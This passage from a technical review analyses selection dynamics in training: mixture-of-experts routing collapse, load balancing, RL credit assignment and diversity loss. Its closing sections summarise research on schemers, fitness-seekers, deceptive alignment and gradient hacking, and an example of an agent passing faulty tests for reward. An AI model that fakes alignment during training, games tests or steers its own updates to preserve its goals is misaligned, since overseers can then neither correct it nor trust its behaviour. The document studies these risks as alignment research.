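Top-k selection changes the competition, because a plain softmax never gives a component a share of zero. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write out the gradient for a single token. If expert j is among the chosen, with share p_j and output E_j, and the whole layer outputs h, the loss C changes with the expert's score at the rate

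p_j ∇C · (E_j − h)

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. For an expert outside the top k, the rate is zero, however useful that expert would have been. With k = 1 and shares that add up to one, h equals E_j, so even the chosen expert's score gets no gradient from the task.

An unchosen expert's score for a token can still change, because all tokens share the router's weights. Training on other tokens may raise that score enough to put the expert in the top k. The layer's output for the token then jumps, and the loss on that token may rise. The gradient does not account for this jump, so the no-takeover argument does not apply, and a worse expert can replace a better one for that token in one step.

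### A favoured expert learns faster

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built layers with up to thousands of experts and models with up to 137 billion parameters. They noticed that the router tended to settle on the same few experts for every input, and attributed this to a feedback loop in which favoured experts train faster and so are selected even more. They noted that Eigen and colleagues had observed the same problem in 2013. To counter it, they added random noise to the scores before selection and penalised unequal use of the experts. This concentration is now called routing collapse, and *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) notes that it leaves the remaining experts undertrained.

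An expert learns in proportion to its share, so an expert with nine times another's share learns nine times as fast from the same error.

Collapse still occurs in small models without top-k selection. *ECo-MoE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained four experts to control simulated robots while the robots' bodies evolved. A softmax router weighted the experts according to the body plan. Without a term that rewarded different routing for different bodies, the router quickly settled on a single expert. Even with the term, several experts in an eight-expert model had almost no share of the routing throughout the run shown in the paper.

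None of these observations shows a worse expert winning. The experts begin with the same design, and nobody measured their standalone losses during the collapse. The winner also receives most of the training, so it probably becomes the best expert even if it wasn't at the start.

The feedback can favour different experts on different inputs. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that when a token with features x goes to expert i, the router's weights for that expert and the expert's own input weights both change along x. If the expert's score on x rises, it also rises on tokens with similar features. An early lead can therefore grow on only one kind of input, which leads experts to specialise.

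Ahrac and colleagues tested how much routing depends on this history. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model whose router had no trained weights and sent each token to the experts whose past tokens it most resembled, with a correction for load. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a trained router with the same correction. Much of what a router learns may therefore be a record of which tokens each expert has already received, and that record need not identify the expert with the lowest loss.

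### Joint training of experts and shares

Xu and colleagues analyse a simple model in which experts and shares change together. It has one target y for all inputs, the loss is half the squared error, and training can move each expert's output E_i freely. The shares follow softmax gradient flow, and the experts follow

dE_i/dt = −η p_i R

where R is the error of the combined output and η is the experts' learning rate relative to the router's. The model has no top-k selection, noise or weight decay.

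When the experts learn slowly, the shares at first change almost as they would if the experts were fixed. Over any given training time, the shares in the two cases differ by at most a constant times η. So if the shares would concentrate on a few experts when the experts are fixed, they do the same for a while when the experts learn slowly.

For every positive η, however, all shares converge to positive values. With n experts, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2ηt/n). The error also drives the logits, so they change by only a finite amount in total, and no share can converge to zero. The experts learn to match the target too quickly for the router to eliminate any of them.

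Two experts with scalar outputs show how the learning rate affects the winner (own calculation). The target is 1. Expert A outputs 0.5 and has a share of 0.1, while expert B outputs 0 and has the other 0.9. B is worse but has a large head start. Let p be A's share, D = E_A − E_B, and r the amount by which the combined output falls short of 1. Then

dD/dt = η(2p − 1)r and dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Dr

Both D² and η/(p(1 − p)) change at the rate 2η(2p − 1)Dr, so their difference,

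D² − η/(p(1 − p)),

stays constant. It starts at 0.25 − 11.1η. For A to reach an equal share, D² would have to be 0.25 − 7.1η at that moment, which is negative when η is above about 0.035. With faster experts than that, B catches up in quality before A can catch up in share.

| η | Final share of A | Final output of A | Final output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.62 | 1.04 |

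With η = 1, B keeps its head start but ends as the better expert. Whenever the combined output of two experts matches the target, their errors, weighted by share, must cancel, so the expert with the larger share has the smaller error.

Even when the experts learn, the worse of two cannot overtake the better one in this model. As with fixed components, squared error favours the better expert whenever the shares are equal, so B can pass A only after becoming the better expert. This result does not extend to three or more experts or to log loss.

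The theorem's guarantee of a positive share is weak in practice. For the run with η = 0.01, it guarantees B a share of at least about 10⁻³⁹⁵, while B ends with about 2 per cent. In a model with top-k selection, either share could be too small for the router ever to choose that expert.

The loss function also matters. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) study the same kind of weighted sum as a model of attention, with trainable vectors in place of experts. They use logistic loss, the two-class form of log loss, which keeps falling as the output grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the logits. When all components start with equal shares, the share of the component with the lowest initial standalone loss tends to one, and the ranking of the components never changes during training.

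Their theorem does not cover a worse component that starts with a larger share. But for two components, the constant above still applies, because logistic loss changes only the size of r. If the initially worse component starts with a large enough share, its share tends to one, and again it becomes the better component first.

Varre and colleagues find that the shares separate only partly under squared error, which agrees with Xu and colleagues. They find a similarly weak effect when the model has to match a fixed probability distribution. Language modelling is probably closer to that case, since the next word is usually uncertain and the best predictions need only finite logits.

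### Feedback strong enough for two stable outcomes

Neither joint-training model includes decay, which can turn a head start into a permanent barrier. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, adds it to a model of two experts. Each time the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises by an amount proportional to a, while all scores decay at rate γ. A softmax with temperature T turns scores into selection probabilities. For small steps, the difference y between the two scores follows

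dy/dt = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h

where h is a constant drift in favour of the first expert.

Without drift, two experts share the load equally as long as a is at most 2γT. Above that threshold, the equal split is unstable, and one of them takes most of the load. With N experts, the equal split becomes unstable when a exceeds NγT.

An expert can win even when drift works against it, provided it starts with enough of the load. With a = 4, γ = T = 1 and a drift of 0.5 against expert 1, solving the equation for its rest points shows that expert 1 ends with about 96 per cent of the load if it starts above 63 per cent, and about 1 per cent if it starts below that. The drift would have to exceed 1.07 for expert 1 to lose its lead from any starting point.

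If drift represents a difference in quality, this is a head-start effect in which the worse expert wins. But the model assumes the positive frequency dependence that causes the effect, because an expert's score rises whenever the router selects it, regardless of its output or whether any loss falls. The potential that the equation descends does not measure performance.

Kiselev's simulations of the update rule reproduced the predicted effects of history on load. Tests with small trained networks provide less direct evidence. In one test, two experts with hidden layers of four neurons classified handwritten digits, and a constant bias pushed the router towards one expert. Accuracy fell as the bias grew, and a load-balancing penalty prevented most of the fall. The experimenter supplied the bias, so these runs do not show that collapse starts by itself. When each token went to a single expert,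 some experts became almost impossible to revive, which the smooth equation does not predict.

### Recovery of a suppressed expert in a Transformer

Xu and colleagues also tested recovery in a six-layer Transformer with about 50 million parameters, eight experts per layer and top-2 routing. They trained it on news text with AdamW and no load balancing. After 29,950 steps, they chose one less-used expert in each of the four middle layers and suppressed it for 1,024 steps. They then set its average probability to 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04 and let it compete again.

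From each starting point, they trained two copies on the same data in the same order. One copy trained normally. For the other, they found the news category on which the suppressed expert had the highest probability, and averaged that category's gradients for the router weights of that expert and a more popular one. Text in that category could then no longer shift the router toward one of the two experts over the other. An expert counted as recovered when its average probability was at least 0.05 at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart. Runs that had not recovered by step 1,024 were counted as taking 1,024 steps.

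| | No capacity limit | Capacity factor 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 16 | 8 |
| Average steps to recovery, normal training | 796.25 | 810.50 |
| Delay with averaged gradients | 44.25 | 59.00 |
| 95% confidence interval for the delay | 31.25 to 57.50 | 39.50 to 81.00 |
| Recovered by step 1,024, normal training | 44.5% | 40.6% |
| Recovered by step 1,024, averaged gradients | 35.9% | 32.0% |

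The delays are about 6 and 7 per cent. Because the two copies differed only in the averaging, the experiment shows that the gradient contrast between experts speeds up recovery. Recovery does not depend on that contrast alone, since about a third of the experts recovered without it. Averaging also makes the gradients smaller, which could cause some of the delay. Xu and colleagues suggest a control with gradients of matched size but did not run one. They also chose average recovery time as the summary measure after seeing the results.

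Rarer experts recovered less often. Without a capacity limit, 86 per cent of those that started at 0.04 recovered under normal training, compared with 11 per cent of those that started at 0.005. This fits any theory in which a rarer expert has to grow more to recover, so it can't be used to distinguish the logarithmic recovery law from the slower one.

The experiment did not compare the experts' standalone losses, so it doesn't show whether a worse expert can recover. The researchers also imposed the suppression themselves, whereas in routing collapse a rival's growth causes it. The recovery threshold of 0.05 is well below the equal share of 0.125, so an expert could count as recovered once it was competing again, even if it didn't win.

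### Load balancing as imposed negative frequency dependence

Developers usually prevent collapse by favouring underused experts. This deliberately creates negative frequency dependence, which can keep a worse expert in the model even if that expert corrects none of the better expert's errors.

Suppose each token goes to one of two experts, and B's average loss is 0.2 higher than A's. If B's share is s, the task loss is 0.2s above A's. Without balancing, B has the same disadvantage at every share and dies out. Now add a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the squared shares, a sum that is smallest when all shares are equal, as *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows. The part of the total loss that depends on s is

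0.2s + 0.2[s² + (1 − s)²]

The slope of the loss is 0.8s − 0.2, so the loss is lowest at s = 0.25 (own calculation). B's fitness minus A's is 0.2 − 0.8s, so B grows when its share is below 0.25 and settles at that value.

For a loss gap d and a penalty strength c, B's long-run share is ½ − d/(4c) if c is greater than d/2, and zero otherwise, so no penalty of this kind can give B more than half.

| Balancing method | Long-run share of B | Increase in task loss |
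|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| Penalty strength 0.2 | 25% | 0.05 |
| Penalty strength 1 | 45% | 0.09 |
| Bias adjusted until loads are equal | 50% | 0.10 |

The losses in this example are fixed. In real training, the extra share also gives B more gradient, so B may improve until it performs well enough to justify that share. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the lack of gradient for rarely used experts as one reason imbalance harms performance.

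The standard auxiliary loss is λN Σ f_i P_i, where f_i is the fraction of assignments that expert i receives, P_i is its average router probability and λ sets the strength. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this loss serves both to prevent collapse and to spread work evenly over the hardware. The model may need uneven specialisation, which would conflict with the hardware's need for even loads.

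Training treats f_i as a constant. Yoon and colleagues show that the gradient for each token is then proportional to Jf, where J is the softmax matrix and f is the vector of fractions f_i, so the gradient for expert i's logit contains the factor p_i. Under plain gradient descent, the auxiliary loss therefore does little to raise the scores of very rare experts and works mainly by lowering those of overused ones.

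This loss also makes it harder for the router to tell experts apart, because every token changes the weights for every expert. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their balancing method. With the auxiliary loss and another standard penalty on the scores, the average similarity between two experts' router weights was 0.57 to 0.63 across three layers, where 1 means the same direction. With the bias method, it was 0.13 to 0.32.

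*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced the bias method, which adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score before top-k selection. The method raises the bias when the expert is underused and lowers it when the expert is overused. In the version that Ahrac and colleagues used, each change has a fixed size of 0.001, so a gap of 1 between two scores closes after about 500 updates if one bias rises while the other falls. The change isn't multiplied by p_i, so a rare expert's bias moves as fast as a common one's.

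The biases keep moving until the loads are equal, so they eventually offset any constant difference in quality, as in the last row of the table. The method's updates also do not descend the training loss, so the first premise of the no-takeover argument fails. Xu and colleagues cite Han and Zhong (2025), who give this kind of assignment a primal–dual formulation. In such a formulation, the biases act roughly like prices that adjust until demand for each expert matches its target.

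The drawback shown in the table may rarely arise, because experts specialise and the router can give each one the tokens it handles best. The 2024 paper reports that biases gave better performance and balance than an auxiliary loss in models with up to 3 billion parameters. In the runs of Ahrac and colleagues, perplexity was 15.01 with biases and 15.09 with the auxiliary loss. The busiest expert carried 8 per cent more than the average load with biases and 53 per cent more with the auxiliary loss.

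In Kiselev's model, balancing also removes the dependence on history. Negative feedback of strength ρ reduces a to a − ρ, so in the example with a = 4, any ρ of at least 2 leaves a single stable outcome.

### Whether large models use worse experts than they could

Balanced loads do not guarantee that each token goes to the right experts. Yoon and colleagues tested this in four open models by rerouting tokens without changing any weights. They used reasoning texts that had led to correct answers. For each token, they tried 32 alternative sets of experts of the same size, drawn mostly from those the router scored highly, and compared the probability each set gave to the next token in the text.

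In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes. These results are for the last layer, on difficult mathematics problems:

| Average probability under alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's choice | Best of the 33 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.5 or below | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

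The gap averages about 3 percentage points over all tokens, and nearly all of it comes from the harder ones. The other three models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 12 to 25 points on the hardest tokens.

These gaps exaggerate the possible improvement. The best of 33 routes would beat the average one even if the differences were random, and the comparison uses the correct next token, which is not available when the router chooses. The ranks are more informative. On the hardest tokens, the router's choice was among the ten best routes 37 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random choice. It was the best route only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a random choice. The router therefore does little better than chance on these tokens, at least among experts it already scores highly.

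Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the missing gradient for unchosen experts. Load balancing cannot replace that gradient, because neither the auxiliary loss nor the bias method depends on what an unchosen expert would have output. An early routing choice can therefore persist for a token even when a better set of experts is available, much like a head-start effect.

To test whether routing could be improved, they retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 per cent of the parameters, to prefer alternative routes with lower loss. In both models they tried, the chance of solving a competition problem within k attempts rose slightly for most values of k. However, the gap on the hardest tokens did not close. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 19.2 points before the update and 20.5 after.

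Large models probably send some difficult tokens to worse experts than they could. But "worse" here describes a set of experts on one token, and an expert that is wrong for that token may still have a low standalone loss over the whole training data. Yoon and colleagues studied finished models, so their results cannot show whether the chosen experts were ever rare or displaced better ones. Finding this out would require following the same experts through training and measuring each one's loss on tokens that the router sends elsewhere.

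## Training in which reward depends on the current mix

A load-balancing rule makes an expert's fitness depend on its share by design. Reinforcement learning can create the same dependence without such a rule, whenever the reward for one output depends on what else the model produces. The simplest comparison is with experiments that fix each component's reward.

### Fixed rewards: conditional policies in language models

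Barzdukas and colleagues built their Alice and Bob mixture from 375 school science questions, with four transcripts for each. They then rewarded correct answers to 480 A-labelled questions, regardless of which name the model gave. Alice answers these questions and Bob refuses them, so Alice gets more reward whatever their shares. This training raised her share to nearly one, averaged over five random seeds.

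Accuracy on A should have doubled along with her share, but it rose by little more than half. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their test, which always took the model's most probable output and so magnified small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy on A doubled from 30 to 60 per cent. Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy rose from 46 to 92 per cent on A and fell from 44 per cent to zero on B.

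The effect also occurs without named policies. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and answered only A-labelled questions, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered only B-labelled ones. Training on B-labelled questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A-labelled questions from 40 to 95 per cent and lowered accuracy on them from 55 to 11 per cent. The worse policy took over on A-labelled questions because the two kinds of question share parameters and only answers to B-labelled questions were rewarded.

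A version with twenty policies and six labels tests whether a policy can grow from a smaller share. Each policy answers questions with three of the labels and refuses the rest. Training used labels A, D and F, which only one policy answers in full. Of the others, nine answer two of these labels, nine answer one, and one answers none. The best policy therefore gets 50 per cent more reward than the next best. Each policy started with a share of about 5 per cent, and the best policy's share rose to nearly 100 per cent. Accuracy reached about 60 per cent on A, D and F and fell to zero on B, C and E.

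The model whose policies depend on the year in the prompt started with unequal shares of three policies, which answer questions dated up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. These policies supplied 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the transcripts, respectively, and the 2024 policy began with a share of 78 per cent. Training on 2025 questions raised the 2025 policy's share to 81 per cent, so the 2026 policy had at most 19 per cent when training on 2026 questions began. It ended with 96 per cent.

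The first of these two stages also offers some evidence on whether an early lead grows between equally good policies, since the 2025 and 2026 policies answer 2025 questions equally well. If the policies had kept the 3:1 ratio of their transcripts, the 2025 policy could not have passed 75 per cent. It reached 81 per cent, which suggests that its lead grew, as the theorem on tied rewards predicts. The evidence is weak because the model's starting ratio may have differed from 3:1, and because testing with the most probable output exaggerates the leading policy's share.

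In all these experiments, the winner was the policy that did best on the questions that earned rewards. Some winners started rare, but none needed an advantage that depended on how common they were.

### Payoffs that come from other components

Now let each component's payoff depend on which other component it meets. Let M_ij be the payoff to type i when it meets type j, and let training credit each type with its own average payoff:

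F_i = Σ_j M_ij p_j

When type j makes up the whole population, its payoff is M_jj, so M_jj is its standalone performance. Suppose every type, including j, loses b when it meets type j. Every type's fitness then falls by b p_j. The differences between fitnesses don't change, so the replicator equation and softmax gradient flow give exactly the same paths, but type j's standalone performance falls by b. When training credits each type only with its own payoff, a type can be arbitrarily bad alone without losing any competitive success.

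Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so if p is each type's share of the population, fitness is p_scissors − p_paper for rock, p_rock − p_scissors for paper and p_paper − p_rock for scissors. Average fitness is always zero. Under the replicator equation, the logarithms of the three shares change at rates that add to zero, so the product of the shares stays constant and the population cycles for ever. If rock peaks at 90 per cent with the others at 5 per cent each, the product is 0.00225, and each type's share later falls as low as 0.9 per cent.

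The shares also cycle under softmax gradient flow. If v_i = exp(−q_i), the product and the sum of the three v_i both stay constant, which confines the shares to a closed loop. In a cycle where the highest share reached is 90 per cent, the lowest is about 4 per cent.

If everyone who meets scissors loses a further 1, a population of only scissors earns −1, while one of only rock or only paper earns 0. The cycle does not change, so scissors, now the worst type, still grows from a few per cent to 90 per cent each time and then loses its lead to rock. The worse component takes over temporarily because fitness depends on the shares. No function of the shares can keep falling around such a cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the shares do.

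Hennes and colleagues plotted these cycles for both kinds of training. In a biased version of the game, the time-averaged shares converged to the game's equilibrium under the replicator equation but not under softmax policy gradient.

The same arithmetic applies to a benefit that all predictors share. Suppose training updates a population of predictors after each example, and the system outputs their average prediction. Suppose also that this output can affect what happens next, and that one type of predictor steers it to make the next example easier. Every predictor then does better on that example, so the steering type gains no share of the population. If steering raises a predictor's own loss by 0.01 and lowers every predictor's next loss by 0.1, a population of steering predictors would have a net loss 0.09 lower than one without steering, yet steering dies out. For steering to spread,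 training would have to credit the later gain to the predictors that caused it, or select between whole populations.

### How much credit prevents the prisoner's dilemma

Whether training follows a shared loss depends on how it assigns credit. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) represents this choice with a number, α. Training credits each sample with its own expected reward plus α times its effect on the total reward of the other samples in its group. With α = 1, the update is the gradient of the group's average reward, so a shared loss exists. With α = 0, training credits each sample only with its own expected reward.

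In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the share of cooperators is p, a cooperator earns 1 + p less than a defector, but its partners earn 4 − p more. The cooperator's advantage in training is therefore

−(1 + p) + α(4 − p)

This is negative near p = 1 when α is below 2/3, so a few defectors can invade a population of cooperators. It is positive near p = 0 when α is above 1/4, so a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors. The two types coexist when α is between 1/4 and 2/3.

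| α | Long-run share of cooperators | Long-run average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 |

Defection, which performs worse on its own, can grow from a small share to take over completely only if training counts less than a quarter of each type's effect on its partners. Softmax training with α = 0 reaches the same outcome as the replicator equation, but defectors take about 80 units of time to grow from 1 to 99 per cent, compared with 6.6 under the replicator equation.

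Language models trained this way learn to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and on two games about dividing items. They called the dilemma's moves A and B so that the models would not recognise it. Each agent learned from its own reward by a form of GRPO that compares its return with its returns in other games played from the same random seed. The partner's reward is not part of this comparison, so α is 0. The models began with cooperative tendencies, but average rewards in all three games converged to the level that greedy play earns.

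This is the closest that language-model training comes to a takeover by a behaviour that performs worse when everyone adopts it. However, how rare greedy play was at the start cannot be inferred from average reward alone. Players in a repeated game can also reward and punish each other, which the calculation above leaves out.

Training every agent on the sum of all rewards would set α to 1, but an agent that always cooperates is easy for outsiders to exploit. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which adds a term that reinforces moves helping the opponent if the agent has recently done well and discourages them if it has recently done badly. Agents trained with this method earned higher joint payoffs and resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

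Standard GRPO has another problem when a sample's reward depends on the other samples in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, and that average includes the rewards that the sample has changed. Gao and colleagues prove that with K samples per group this makes α equal to −1/(K − 1), so a sample gains credit by lowering the others' rewards. With two samples, α is −1, and a defector's advantage in the prisoner's dilemma is 5 at every mix.

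Other common kinds of training depend on the mix in different ways:

- **Zero-sum self-play and adversarial training.** One side's gain is the other's loss, so the sum of rewards gives no signal and each side must learn from its own. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) is an example from safety training. Strategies can cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, which allows temporary takeovers.
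- **Preferences between a model's own samples.** If each sample's reward is the fraction of other samples it beats, the total is constant, and a population with only one kind of answer always scores one half. An answer that beats every other wins from any starting share. If the judge's preferences are circular, the answers cycle.
- **Data generated by the model.** Suppose a fixed checker accepts a fraction a_i of strategy i's answers and the model then copies the accepted ones. The new shares are proportional to p_i a_i, so fitness is fixed and the best strategy wins. If the model instead rewards agreement with its own other samples, an answer's fitness equals its share. A wrong answer that starts at 40 per cent then beats a right one at 35 per cent, but a rare answer cannot invade.

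The complete takeover in the prisoner's dilemma requires that reward change with the current mix, and that the winning type lower others' rewards without that loss being counted in its own credit. Self-play in partly cooperative games meets the second condition when each player learns from its own reward. So does any group reward in which one sample can lower the scores of the rest.

### A target that moves: matching pennies

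When reward depends on the mix, a component that was losing share because it performed worse may become the best one. Hennes and colleagues tested how quickly softmax policy gradient can respond to such a change. They used matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the learner earns 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of T rounds and tails for the rest. Always playing tails would earn a total of 0.2T, and the learner's regret is how far its own total falls short of that.

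The learner saw the payoff of every action in every round, which removed sampling noise. With two actions, regret grew roughly as √T. When Hennes and colleagues added a third action, which forfeits the round and always earns −1, regret grew linearly with T, even though they chose the best step size for each T. Hedge, which matches the replicator equation in continuous time, had nearly constant regret in both versions.

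A continuous-time calculation shows how a useless action can do so much harm. Let v_i = exp(−q_i) again, with v_i = 3 for all three actions at the start. After a first phase of length t, the v values for tails and forfeit each exceed the value for heads by c, where c³ ≈ 162t. In the second phase, heads and forfeit earn the same reward, so the gap between them stays at c while tails catches up with heads. Catching up takes c³/108, or 1.5t. Without the forfeit action it would take only t, and each further useless action would add another 0.5t.

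In the test, t is 0.4T. With two actions, the learner switches to tails after 0.8T rounds and earns about 0.4T − 0.4T + 0.2T = 0.2T, so its regret is small compared with T. With the forfeit action, the switch would take 0.6T rounds after round t, which is all the rounds that remain, so the learner earns about −0.2T and its regret is 0.4T.

The opponent in this test follows a fixed schedule, so the learner's mix does not affect its rewards. In self-play, the opponent would also react, and slow adaptation could let an outdated strategy keep its lead for a long time.

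Updates closer to the replicator equation adapt faster. But when the learner sees the reward only for the action it takes, they become noisier, as the sampled natural gradient does, because they divide the reward by that action's probability. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, tested versions that limit this division on two simple single-agent control tasks. The version without any limit was clearly less reliable at catching a falling ball. Their method did substantially worse than softmax policy gradient at balancing a pole, whatever the setting.

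### Loss of diversity in language models

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's answers less varied. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this diversity collapse and notes that it lowers Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), both wording and meaning become less varied.

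d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the loss separately from accuracy. Their benchmark contains problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program that identifies which solution an answer gives. They defined diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem give different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, training reduced diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and five kinds of problem. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22.

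These rewards did not depend on the mix, since every correct solution earned the same amount. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss to a feedback loop in which the model samples a slightly more common solution more often and so reinforces it more often. Softmax updates make early leads grow in this way among equally rewarded solutions.

Chance may also contribute to the loss of strategies. In simulations with three strategies, *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) found that their shares drifted almost neutrally under GRPO until noise led one strategy to take over completely. This had happened in half of the runs by about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, but in none by 5,000 steps with batches of 64. Larger batches should therefore slow the loss of strategies if noise causes it, but they would not stop the average softmax update from widening a strategy's lead.

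To preserve rare solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and trained on all the stored examples equally. Apart from a correction for length, replaying m solutions pushes the logit of solution i by 1/m − p_i. This push is positive when p_i is below 1/m, and it does not vanish as p_i approaches zero. Replay therefore adds negative frequency dependence without the factor that makes ordinary softmax updates slow for rare components. Replay raised both diversity and accuracy.

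A different approach is to reward rare strategies more. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, used a language model to group answers by strategy and gave correct answers from smaller groups more weight. In a simplified version, a strategy with success rate a_i and share p_i has fitness a_i/p_i. The shares settle where these ratios are equal, so each strategy's long-run share is proportional to its success rate. If one strategy succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the only other succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the first keeps a quarter of the total.

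The worse strategy persists here because training credits each strategy with its own reward but does not penalize it for making others in its group less rare. In a large group, the total reward is Σ p_i(a_i/p_i) = Σ a_i, which does not depend on the shares, so the gradient of the total would be zero.

Diversity bonuses that compare pairs of samples behave differently. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four answers of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus equal to the fraction of the other samples that differed. With two samples, both get the same bonus, so it cancels when GRPO compares them. With more samples, part of the bonus survives. Their formula gives these long-run shares:

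| Method | Quality 1 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 samples | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 4 samples | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 79% | 21% | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward only (α = 0) | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit (α = 1) | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% |

In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the trained shares matched it closely, with absolute errors that added up to at most 0.018. Worse answers can therefore persist or disappear under the same reward, depending on how much of the bonus the update preserves.

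Training can even make a model worse on the measure it is rewarded for. Gao and colleagues next rewarded the same model for matching the spread of opinion in surveys from many countries. Before training, its squared error on new questions was 0.20. GRPO with two samples raised this to 0.49 as the model settled on majority answers, while training with full credit lowered it to 0.08. The reward was an unbiased estimate of the negative of this error, so gradient flow on the group's average reward could not have raised the error on the training questions. Larger groups reduced GRPO's error only to 0.18.

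### Fitness as a guide to motivations

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies similar reasoning to what an AI system will try to do. Its components are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it. Researchers might measure this by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of actions change. Influence corresponds to share, although the influences of different patterns need not add up to one.

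A pattern is fit if the actions it favours cause it to gain influence. Mallen and Shlegeris judge this with a causal graph that runs from an action, through reward, to influence after training. Their example is a coding agent whose reward combines passed tests with a score from another model. A pattern that aims only to pass the correct tests is less fit than one that also passes the faulty tests and gets a high score from the other model.

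Models with three kinds of motivation can reach the highest fitness in this graph. Fitness-seekers want reward, influence or something closely tied to them. Schemers have a different long-term goal, such as power, and seek influence as a means to it. Models of the third kind have several narrower motives that together earn full reward on the training tasks. All three can behave identically during training and very differently afterwards. Similarly, Alice and a policy that answered every question would earn the same reward on A-labelled questions. Selection does not favour any of the three, so the outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, such as habits from earlier training and a bias towards simpler motives.

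Barzdukas and colleagues describe their policy selection as a clean special case of this model. Both treat fitness as fixed, because in the basic graph a pattern's fitness does not depend on which other patterns are influential. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that this assumption may fail. For example, a system penalised early for one way of cheating may never try it again, even if a subtler version would earn more. They write that the model will not be very helpful if motivations depend strongly on such accidents of history. Similarly, in a softmax mixture, a component with almost no share gets almost no update, however fit it is.

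Credit assignment also affects which motivations training selects. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a pattern that seeks reward for a whole training episode with one that seeks only the return credited to its current action. The two are equally fit if the only reward comes at the end of the episode. If rewards arrive at several points, or the algorithm limits the size of individual updates, actions in the same episode can have conflicting incentives, and selection then favours the pattern that seeks only the current action's return.

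A later note, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the model's most important omission is reflection, because a system may change its motives by reasoning about them. It also predicts that cultural processes will matter once copies of a system can communicate and remember more effectively. For example, the original essay describes how a pattern could spread without a gradient update through a memory that all copies can read and write.

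## Selfish subnetworks and the analogy with selfish genes

Mallen and Shlegeris treat training as a process that selects whatever earns reward. Other alignment researchers have asked whether part of a network could instead survive by influencing how training updates it. Biology has a precedent in selfish genes, which spread by getting into more than their fair share of offspring, even when they harm the animals that carry them.

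### Why alignment researchers ask

A network that has to handle many kinds of input may learn to search for good answers instead of storing one for each situation. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and points out that its objective has to agree with the training loss only on the training data. If the network can recognise that it is being trained, it may behave as intended so that training doesn't change its objective, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

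A deceptively aligned network, like the schemers that Mallen and Shlegeris describe, can do as well in training as an honest one, so it could survive without frequency dependence.

Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, made the stronger claim that such a network might act in ways that make gradient descent update it in a particular direction, such as one that preserves its objective. A review posted under the essay separates the question of whether a network could do this from the question of whether training would ever produce one that does. The second question matters more for takeover from rarity, because a component has to arise and grow before it can protect itself.

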